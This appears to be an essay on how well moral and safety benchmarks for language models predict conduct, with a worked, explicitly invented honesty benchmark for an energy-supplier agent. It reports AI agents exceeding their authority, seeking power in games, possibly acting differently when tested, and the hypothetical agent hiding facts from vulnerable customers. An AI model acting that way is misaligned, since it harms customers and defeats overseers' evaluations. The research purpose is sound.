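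Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. It defines stated preferences as the principles a model endorses in general terms, and revealed preferences as the patterns in its decisions about concrete cases.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care. They got the stated ranking by asking models which of two values mattered more, and the revealed ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, each of which set some values against others. The two rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first in their choices. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly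 different from zero, so the results show that the stated rankings were poor guides to the revealed ones, but not that they were the reverse of them.

The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". When only the questions about stated values allowed these answers, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because its weak preferences no longer counted. When the dilemmas allowed them too, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because few definite choices remained.

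Even "revealed" choices are usually only text. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models "Is it right to report?" and then "Do you report?", and treats the second answer as a behavioural intention. But a model that answers "yes" hasn't actually reported anyone. A tool call in a simulation is closer to conduct, and one in a real company is closer still.

Chiu and colleagues tested whether their value rankings predict anything outside their own dilemmas. They used HarmBench, which measures how well models resist malicious requests, such as requests for help with cybercrime. Across 28 models, ratings for six of the 16 values correlated significantly with safety on HarmBench. Models that gave more weight to privacy, truthfulness and respect tended to be safer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), while those that gave more weight to care, learning and sustainability tended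 to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55).

These are among the more encouraging results on prediction, but they have three weaknesses. The six correlations depend on one another, because every win for one value in a dilemma is a loss for another. Many of the models belong to the same families. The analysis also does not adjust for general ability, which could affect both the choices and the HarmBench scores. Even so, the negative correlation for care should worry benchmark designers, because rewarding care would, in this sample, have favoured models that were more likely to help criminals.

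### From adventure games to simulated jobs

MACHIAVELLI, released by Alexander Pan and colleagues in 2023, was an early attempt to score conduct instead of opinions. It has AI agents play text-based adventure games and measures how much power they seek and how much harm they do. The games make winning conflict with behaving well, whereas asking an agent whether theft is wrong creates no such conflict. A weakness is that an agent may steal in a game because that is how people play such games, and people who steal in games are not usually dishonest in real life.

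Later tests use situations that agents are more likely to meet at work. Pochampally describes several. ManagerBench makes a model choose between an effective but harmful option and a safer one. AuthorizationBench has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. In the benchmark, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, more often under ordinary work pressure than when somebody had planted malicious instructions. Libert and colleagues' three simulated deployments are also tests of this kind.

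Such tests could serve as the outcome that a moral benchmark has to predict, but they need validating too. Libert and colleagues report that a model's success in one scenario did not predict its success in another. If good conduct at a chemical plant does not predict good conduct in a bank, no single score can predict both.

### Values in real conversations

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. If they do, a test score predicts their conduct only in situations they also take for tests. Records of ordinary use reduce this problem. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, analysed which values the company's assistant Claude expressed in real conversations with users.

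Designers of a moral benchmark can use data of this kind to compare their items with the moral questions users bring, which provides content evidence. They can also check whether a model that ranks honesty highly in the test appeals to honesty more than other models when people ask it for advice, which provides predictive evidence about advice.

The second comparison is difficult because users choose what to talk about. Suppose an assistant mentions honesty in 30% of conversations about relationships and 2% of those about coding. If a fifth of its conversations are about relationships and the rest are about coding, it mentions honesty in 7.6% of them. If a newer version behaves identically but its conversations are split evenly between the two topics, the figure is 16%. The rate more than doubles, which looks like a change in the assistant's values, although only the mix of topics has changed.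 A company could avoid this error by assigning users to the two versions at random, or at least by comparing conversations on the same topic.

Chiu and colleagues point out that users also influence the values a model expresses, for instance by treating it as a mere tool, and that studies of this kind are expensive and hard for outsiders to reproduce. Moreover, a model that speaks warmly of honesty in a conversation may not act honestly. Observational data cannot validate a claim about how it would handle refunds unless the records include what it did with them and whether customers got their money.

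### What 20 models can show

Most comparisons in this field use 10 to 30 models, and many of the scores are unreliable. Both facts limit what researchers can conclude from a correlation.

Unreliable scores make a real relationship look weaker. Suppose that honesty as the theatre's test defines it has a true correlation of 0.6 with honest handling of refunds. If the measure of conduct has a reliability of 0.5 and the test has a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation between the scores is

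0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.35.

Squaring the two correlations shows that honesty accounts for 36% of the differences in conduct, but the estimate from the observed scores is about 13%. A weak correlation may therefore mean that judgement and conduct are hardly related, or that one of them was badly measured. No one can tell which unless researchers report the measures' reliabilities.

A small sample leaves the true correlation uncertain in both directions. The usual method of calculating a 95% interval for an observed correlation *r* across *n* models is to convert *r* to ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert the results back. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.4, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.72, so the test might have no predictive value or might be one of the best predictors available. The correlation of −0.49 in Pochampally's ten models has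 an interval from roughly −0.86 to 0.20. Libert and colleagues tested nine models, and with that many, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value as high as 0.66.

These intervals are also calculated as if the models were independent, although many belong to the same few families. If the 20 models came from six families whose members behaved almost identically, the effective sample would be close to six, and the interval would run from about −0.61 to 0.91. Researchers would need roughly 60 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the example's correlation of 0.35. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models, unusually many for a study of this kind, but they came from only 31 families. Its confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole families instead of single models.

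### Ethics scores as ability scores

If a moral score does predict good conduct, general ability might explain why. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how closely safety benchmarks follow ability. Their title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
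2. They combined these into a single ability score, the weighted total that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured about 71%.
3. They correlated each model's rank on this ability score with its rank on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher was always safer.

| Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
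| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues call the 0.82 correlation between ETHICS and their ability score high. That score captures 71% of the variation in their 12 ability benchmarks, which implies that a typical one correlates with it at about √0.71 = 0.84. By this measure, ETHICS was almost indistinguishable from a typical ability benchmark.

These results come from older models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, that ranged from 0.5 billion to well over 70 billion parameters. Such a wide range inflates correlations with ability, because the smallest models do badly on every kind of test. Today's leading models differ much less in ability, so the correlation for ETHICS could be considerably lower among them.

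ETHICS may still measure something about morality despite its high correlation with ability, since a model has to understand a story before it can judge it. But a developer cannot use ETHICS to show that a new model is more moral as well as more capable. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge tend to correlate with ability while benchmarks of behavioural tendencies do not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as they note, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero with ability.

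The practical danger is that ability can create the appearance of prediction. Suppose that a moral score correlates 0.6 with good conduct, that the score correlates 0.82 with ability, as ETHICS did, and that conduct correlates 0.7 with ability. The correlation that remains after adjusting for ability is

(0.6 − 0.82 × 0.7) / √[(1 − 0.82²)(1 − 0.7²)] ≈ 0.06.

The moral score would then add almost nothing to what the theatre could learn from a mathematics test. The adjustment may remove too much, because understanding what a customer is asking is arguably part of moral competence. But a defender of the score would still need other evidence that it measures more than understanding.

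*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) makes this adjustment for agent-safety benchmarks, using panels of about 20 models. One of these benchmarks, AgentHarm, tests whether agents comply with malicious requests. After adjustment, its safety scores correlated 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), but only 0.13 with scores on a test of agents' misaligned behaviour. Both figures are imprecise with so few models, but they fit a plausible pattern in which a benchmark predicts conduct similar to what it tests much better than it predicts other conduct.

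MoReBench scores written moral reasoning against experts' criteria. Unlike ETHICS scores, its scores seem to be only weakly related to general ability. Chiu et al. found correlations between −0.25 and 0.22 with four other benchmarks, which cover users' preferences, general knowledge and reasoning, mathematics, and coding. They conclude that these benchmarks cannot predict moral reasoning.

This is too strong a conclusion for 14 models from six families. Even if all 14 were independent, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.22 would run from about −0.35 to 0.67, so a substantial link with ability remains possible. All 14 are also fairly strong reasoning models, which reduces the correlations. Unreliable scores could also produce a weak correlation. When Chiu et al. scored the models' final answers as well as their reasoning before answering, the two scores correlated only 0.21, or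 0.47 after a correction for length. A weak correlation with a mathematics test is not very informative if the benchmark ranks the same models so differently depending on which text it scores.

### Do moral benchmarks rank models alike?

If two benchmarks both measure moral competence, they should rank models similarly. Direct evidence is scarce, but figures from Ren and colleagues limit how closely ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI can agree. When two measures correlate *a* and *b* with a third, their correlation with each other cannot exceed *ab* + √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]. With *a* = 0.82 for ETHICS and *b* = −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, the maximum is about 0.09 and the minimum about −0.91. The two benchmarks therefore cannot have agreed to any useful extent across those 26 models, and may have ranked them in nearly opposite orders.

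Scores on ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI may never have been meant to agree, because ETHICS tests moral knowledge and MACHIAVELLI tests conduct. A system that knows what is right but behaves badly would do well on the first and badly on the second. If so, researchers should not call both results "ethics" and average them.

Different ways of scoring the same benchmark can also disagree. Pochampally scored the ten models on how often they agreed with human annotators, and on how often their decisions shifted as intended between paired cases that differed in one relevant fact, such as whether a deletion could be undone. The two scores correlated at −0.53. A crude keyword rule agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the models did, but changed its decision in only 9 of 48 pairs.

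A larger study of safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), analysed eight of them across 134 models. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless requests. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' results, while three explained 77%. A buyer looking for the "safest" model could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the benchmark. Moral benchmarks that reward refusal may have the same problem.

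Desai and colleagues grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. Some benchmarks agreed more closely with others of the same format than with others for the same concept, so two multiple-choice tests of morality could agree mainly because both are multiple-choice. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported measure of bias, had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

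Nobody seems to have given several moral benchmarks, a set of ability tests and a varied set of agent tasks to the same large group of models. Such a study would also have to measure each benchmark's reliability and include more than one format. Evidence from real deployments is even scarcer, because companies hold the records of what their agents do. Even if companies cooperated fully, there may not be 60 independent families of models to test. Researchers could instead train many versions of one model from the same starting weights, varying the moral training while keeping ability nearly the same. They could then check whether the versions with higher moral scores also treat customers better.

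## How would one build the case that a moral benchmark is valid?

Researchers could spend years collecting evidence about a moral benchmark by trying more models, wordings and agent tasks. To build a case for its validity, they have to decide which evidence to collect first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature on educational testing explained how to gather each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing between kinds, which encouraged test developers to pick whatever was convenient.

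### Start with the conclusion

Kane's method starts with the conclusion someone wants to draw from a score and how they want to use the score. The developer writes out the reasoning from the score to that conclusion, including its assumptions, then looks for evidence on the assumptions that seem most doubtful.

His example is an algebra test that decides whether new college students take calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra it requires, and that students above the pass mark know enough of it. It also assumes that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra, and that students who passed would gain little from taking it. If the remedial course is useless, the college has no good reason to send anyone there, however accurately the test measures algebra.

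Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, discusses four kinds of inference. Applied to a moral benchmark for an agent, they are:

1. Scoring leads from a response to a score. It assumes that the mark correctly records what the agent did.
2. Generalisation leads from the score on these cases to the score the agent would get on a wider set of similar cases.
3. Extrapolation leads from test cases to the construct, such as honesty towards real customers.
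4. Decision leads from the construct to an action, such as releasing the agent.

Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for weak evidence for another. For example, 10,000 extra test cases would support generalisation but not a doubtful extrapolation. Kane therefore wants developers first to build a plausible argument, changing the test where it doesn't fit the argument, and then to try to refute that argument.

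### What developers usually report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well developers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. A group of 29 experts then selected 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

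| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Scored at least some answers by exact match with a key | 81.3% |
| Defined the property it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

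The reviewers also judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. Any definition of moral competence will be contested, which is acceptable if readers can see which definition the developer chose. The 53.4% figure for validity evidence is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

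The review describes the field's usual practices better than it describes current moral benchmarks. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the sample omits everything after 2024 and anything that companies released without peer review. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was also only moderate (0.52 after correction for chance).

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the property, measure nothing else, choose representative cases, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but want more explanation from anyone who treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning. The checklist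 applies to every benchmark, and researchers can use Kane's argument to identify which items matter most for a particular conclusion.

### A worked case: honesty at an energy supplier

Suppose an energy supplier has an AI agent that answers customers' online messages about bills, debts and tariffs. The supplier has told the agent to keep customers on their current contracts, and staff have noticed that it sometimes omits facts that would cost the supplier money. They want a benchmark of how honest it is with vulnerable customers, to choose between the current version, A, and a new one, B. The benchmark and its results are invented.

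The designers define honest dealing as saying nothing false about the customer's account, prices or rights, and telling the customer, before they commit to anything, any fact in the agent's records that would probably change their decision. They call a customer vulnerable if bereavement, memory problems, limited English or serious debt makes it harder for them to notice or question a misleading answer.

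The construct excludes kindness and fair pricing, since an agent can be honest about an excessive exit fee. It also excludes mistakes the agent could not have known about, such as a wrong meter reading in the records. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan observe in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that moral benchmarks rarely specify whether they test moral judgement or moral choice. This benchmark tests choice, so an agent that says hiding fees is wrong gets no credit if it hides one. Because the definition covers only what the agent does, the designers are measuring moral performance and will make no claim about moral competence.

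The designers base the answer key on a declared code, the supplier's published promise to tell customers about anything that could save them money. The promise doesn't specify which facts would change somebody's decision, so a panel of debt advisers, a consumer lawyer, a supervisor and people who have been vulnerable customers decides what the agent must disclose in each case. If the panel still disagrees about a case after discussion, the designers score that case separately.

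They choose cases by combining each of the four kinds of vulnerability with each of five facts the supplier might prefer to hide: a refund, a cheaper tariff, a right to cancel, an exit fee and a debt-relief scheme. Each of the 20 combinations has 12 conversations, for a total of 240. The details come from past complaints, and a language model plays the customer.

The designers find several faults in a pilot with 40 conversations. Two raters disagree about nine of them, mostly because the agent gave the crucial fact only through a link. If the raters pass about half the conversations, their agreement after correction for chance is 0.56. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that determine whether a system goes into use. The designers decide that giving the fact only through a link is not enough to pass. The raters then disagree about nine of 100 new conversations, which raises their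 corrected agreement to 0.82.

The designers also test a dummy agent that sends everyone the same message: "You may be owed a refund, and cheaper tariffs may be available." It passes 16 of the 40 conversations. After they change the rubric to require the specific fact, such as "We owe you £84", it passes none.

The simulated customers are also too helpful, because they keep asking whether there is anything else they should know. Caban cites a study that found the same fault in simulated shoppers, which asked more questions and were more polite than real people. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. Simulations were also less accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, which should worry designers whose customers include people with limited English. The designers rewrite the simulated customers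 to match real transcripts.

They then add controls for other explanations of a high or low score. An agent might fail because it can't find the refund in the records, so they ask for each fact directly in a neutral conversation. It might be more open with everybody, so they repeat each request from a customer who shows no sign of vulnerability. Or it might promise money to anyone who asks, so they add 60 conversations with nothing to disclose.

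The designers consider extrapolation their weakest inference, because nobody has shown that behaviour towards simulated customers predicts behaviour towards people. Before the main test, they write down that their interpretation of the score will be refuted if the version that does better in simulation is no more honest with human testers. The testers are actors and former customers who write in their own words and don't know which version they are using.

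| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with simulated vulnerable customers (240 conversations) | 70% | 85% |
| Honest with the same customers showing no vulnerability (240) | 84% | 87% |
| Finds the fact when asked directly | 97% | 98% |
| Invents a refund or discount (60) | 5% | 5% |
| Honest with human testers posing as vulnerable customers (250 per version) | 62% | 74% |

In the main test, B passes 50 cases that A fails and fails 14 that A passes, so it leads by 36 cases out of 240, or 15 percentage points. The standard error is √(50 + 14 − 36²/240)/240, about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 9 to 21 points. Both versions can find the facts, so ignorance does not explain the gap. B's lead is only three points when customers show no vulnerability, so B is not simply more open with everybody. With human testers, B leads by 12 points (interval 4 to 20), which still supports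 the intended interpretation.

Dennis and colleagues warn that a chatbot can change while its name stays the same, and recommend dating each result and documenting the full configuration. The designers' claim could then read:

> We tested versions A and B, as configured on 1 March, on English-language messages about bills, debts and tariffs in which misleading a vulnerable customer would have benefited us. B met our published honesty standard more often than A, with simulated customers (85% against 70%) and with human testers (74% against 62%). These figures do not show how often either version misleads customers in ordinary use.

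### Choosing a version, releasing it and advertising it

The same results support some uses and not others, because each use adds its own assumptions to the argument.

| Use | What else has to be true | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer B to A for these messages | B's lead holds with real customers | Yes, as far as human testers resemble them |
| Release B | B misleads few enough people, and the alternative is no better | No |
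| Advertise B as "an ethical assistant" | B also behaves well on privacy, fairness, safety and much else | No |

The simulation overstated A's honesty by 8 points and B's by 11. The two versions can still be compared because the errors are similar and largely cancel out. But the error matters for a release decision, which depends on how honest B is in absolute terms. If 2,000 vulnerable customers a month asked questions like those in the test, B would mislead 300 of them according to the simulation and 520 according to the human tests.

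Even an accurate figure would not settle whether to release B. As with Kane's remedial course, the decision depends on the alternative. If the supplier's human staff mislead 40% of such customers, B might be an improvement, but if they mislead 5%, B would make things much worse. The benchmark has no data on staff or on how much each customer loses, and an agent that hides one debt-relief scheme may do more damage than another that hides ten small refunds.

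The advertisement's argument fails at a much earlier step. A test of honesty in one company's messages covers too little of ethics for more conversations about tariffs to help.

Some measurement theorists would not call the release decision a question of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it has enough support. Separating them would stop the supplier from calling the benchmark "validated" and letting customers infer that the agent is safe to use. But the two questions are hard to separate here, because the intended use determines which meaning needs evidence. The supplier can choose between versions of the agent knowing only that a higher score means more honesty, but to decide whether to release one, it needs to know what level of honesty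 a score of 85% indicates.

### Links that hold separately and fail together

The supplier might try to fill the gap with another study. Suppose earlier research found that the supplier's supervisors catch 80% of misleading statements in draft letters. If supervisors also check B's messages, the supplier might calculate that only a fifth of B's failures would get through, reducing the failure rate from 26% to about 5%.

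Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why this reasoning can fail even if both studies are sound. He writes Warr(*C*) for the claim that an inference *C* has enough support for its declared use, and states the principle as

Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁).

Evidence can support each of two inferences without supporting drawing one after the other. Reynolds would have the supplier check whether the first study's conclusion matches the second study's starting point, by comparing the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. He calls the question of whether a result extends to unobserved cases "projectibility", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

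In the supplier's case, the letters mostly contained false statements, but nine in ten of B's failures are omissions, which are harder to notice. If supervisors catch 80% of false statements but only 10% of omissions, they will catch 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17% of B's failures. About 22% of vulnerable customers who ask such questions would then still get a misleading answer, over four times the supplier's estimate. The supplier could have spotted the mismatch if the designers had reported omissions and false statements separately.

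Reynolds also gives a real example. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved their answers from sources, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. He accepts that a complete argument of Kane's kind would include the assumptions that link one study to the next. But he argues that different organisations often produce the studies, and nobody checks those assumptions.

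Reynolds also notes that a local study may bypass a benchmark instead of extending it. The energy supplier's 500 conversations with human testers, for example, were enough to choose B without any simulation. The benchmark becomes useful when the supplier wants to judge a version C without hiring testers again. That requires evidence that versions that do better in simulation also tend to do better with people, and so far the supplier has compared only one pair. Even if the two measures were unrelated, they would agree on which of two versions was better about half the time, so the supplier should repeat the human tests on several more versions before relying on the simulation alone.

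### Networks of theory, or narrow tests?

Other critics think the argument-based method requires too little theory. As Reynolds reports, Freiesleben argued in 2026 that a chain of inferences cannot by itself explain what a construct such as "reasoning" means, and that capability benchmarks need a nomological network like the one Cronbach and Meehl described. On this view, the supplier's designers have tested a handful of behaviours and called them honesty. A network would connect honest dealing to other things, and might predict that sales targets make the agent less honest, that politeness makes no difference, and that a version that is honest about refunds is also honest in reports to its managers.

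The supplier needs more or less of this evidence depending on what it claims. The statement about versions A and B describes conduct that people can observe in conversations, and the testers checked it fairly directly. If the supplier claimed that B *is honest*, meaning that B has a general disposition that will show in new jobs, the supplier would need most of the network. That evidence would be hard to get, given the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found among safety benchmarks.

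One could conclude that narrow tests should replace general moral scores altogether. Dennis and colleagues partly support this, as they want shared standards for evaluating ethical reasoning or, failing that, standards suited to particular contexts. A narrow test makes nearly every step of the validity argument easier. The supplier knows which messages its agent receives, has a published code to use as an answer key, and can find out what its staff do. The designer of a general moral benchmark has none of these advantages.

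But a company that develops a general-purpose model cannot test every job its customers will give it, and it still has to decide how to train the model. Narrow tests also make it hard to compare developers, because each company would use its own cases and code. And they can miss problems just outside what they cover. If an energy supplier tests only whether its agent tells customers about refunds, an agent that tells a widow about her refund and then passes her details to a debt collector would get full marks. A general benchmark could at least give warning of such problems, as long as nobody treats a good result as approval for a particular job.

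### Who can afford it?

The human tests in the worked case would take about 167 hours if each of the 500 conversations lasted 20 minutes. If two raters each spent five minutes on every one of the 1,580 scored conversations, that would add about 263 hours. The total of 430 hours is more than eleven weeks of full-time work, not counting the panel, the pilot and writing the cases. A large company can pay for this, but a doctoral student with a conference deadline probably can't.

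Educational testing has had the same problem for decades. Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* says that neither the professional standards nor most leading theorists explain how to weigh different pieces of evidence together, and that test users and developers blame each other for work left undone. In a 2006 passage quoted in a National Assessment Governing Board presentation, Kane admitted that validity theory had been better at providing general frameworks than clear guidance for specific cases.

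Shepard (2016) answers the criticism that Kane's method is impractical by arguing that it helps researchers set priorities, since it identifies the claims that most need investigating. It does, but the most important evidence can also be the most expensive to collect. In the energy supplier's case, testing the weakest inference required 500 conversations with people.

Designers who lack the resources to collect such evidence can make a narrower claim. Without the human testers, the supplier could still have reported how A and B behaved with simulated customers, as long as it disclosed that the customers were simulated. Some of the most useful steps take little work, such as stating the intended use, running a dummy agent and calculating a margin of error. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every item skipped. A buyer could then see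 that nobody had tested the agent with people.

### Who decides what to measure?

The energy supplier wrote the promise that serves as the answer key, chose which topics to test and will decide whether to publish the results. It left fair pricing out of the construct. That makes sense in a test of honesty, but it means B can score 100% while charging the poorest customers the most. The customers on the panel could decide what the agent had to disclose, but not whether honesty was the right thing to test.

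Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that such choices involve power and justice as well as measurement. Developers that top prominent benchmarks gain prestige, citations and public trust, and as models become more expensive, these rewards go increasingly to a few rich companies. The people who write and label the items often have low and unstable pay. In an earlier study of 20 question-answering datasets, Kraft and other researchers found that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones, and that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. Branford and Kraft, drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, call the resulting harm structural because it can come from ordinary practices that each participant could defend.

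OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created, and the two organisations kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a strong score on it. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Outsiders therefore had to take an important step in the argument on trust, although this does not prove that the score was wrong.

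Branford and Kraft go too far when they infer from the review by Bean and colleagues that many benchmarks are "largely useless", since a paper that reports no validation may still describe a good test. Their broader point does not depend on this inference, because a benchmark can measure exactly what its sponsor intended and still leave out what matters to the people affected. To meet this objection, the energy supplier could let debt advisers and customers choose the construct before anyone wrote a case, and have an outside body keep the test conversations and publish the results whichever version won.
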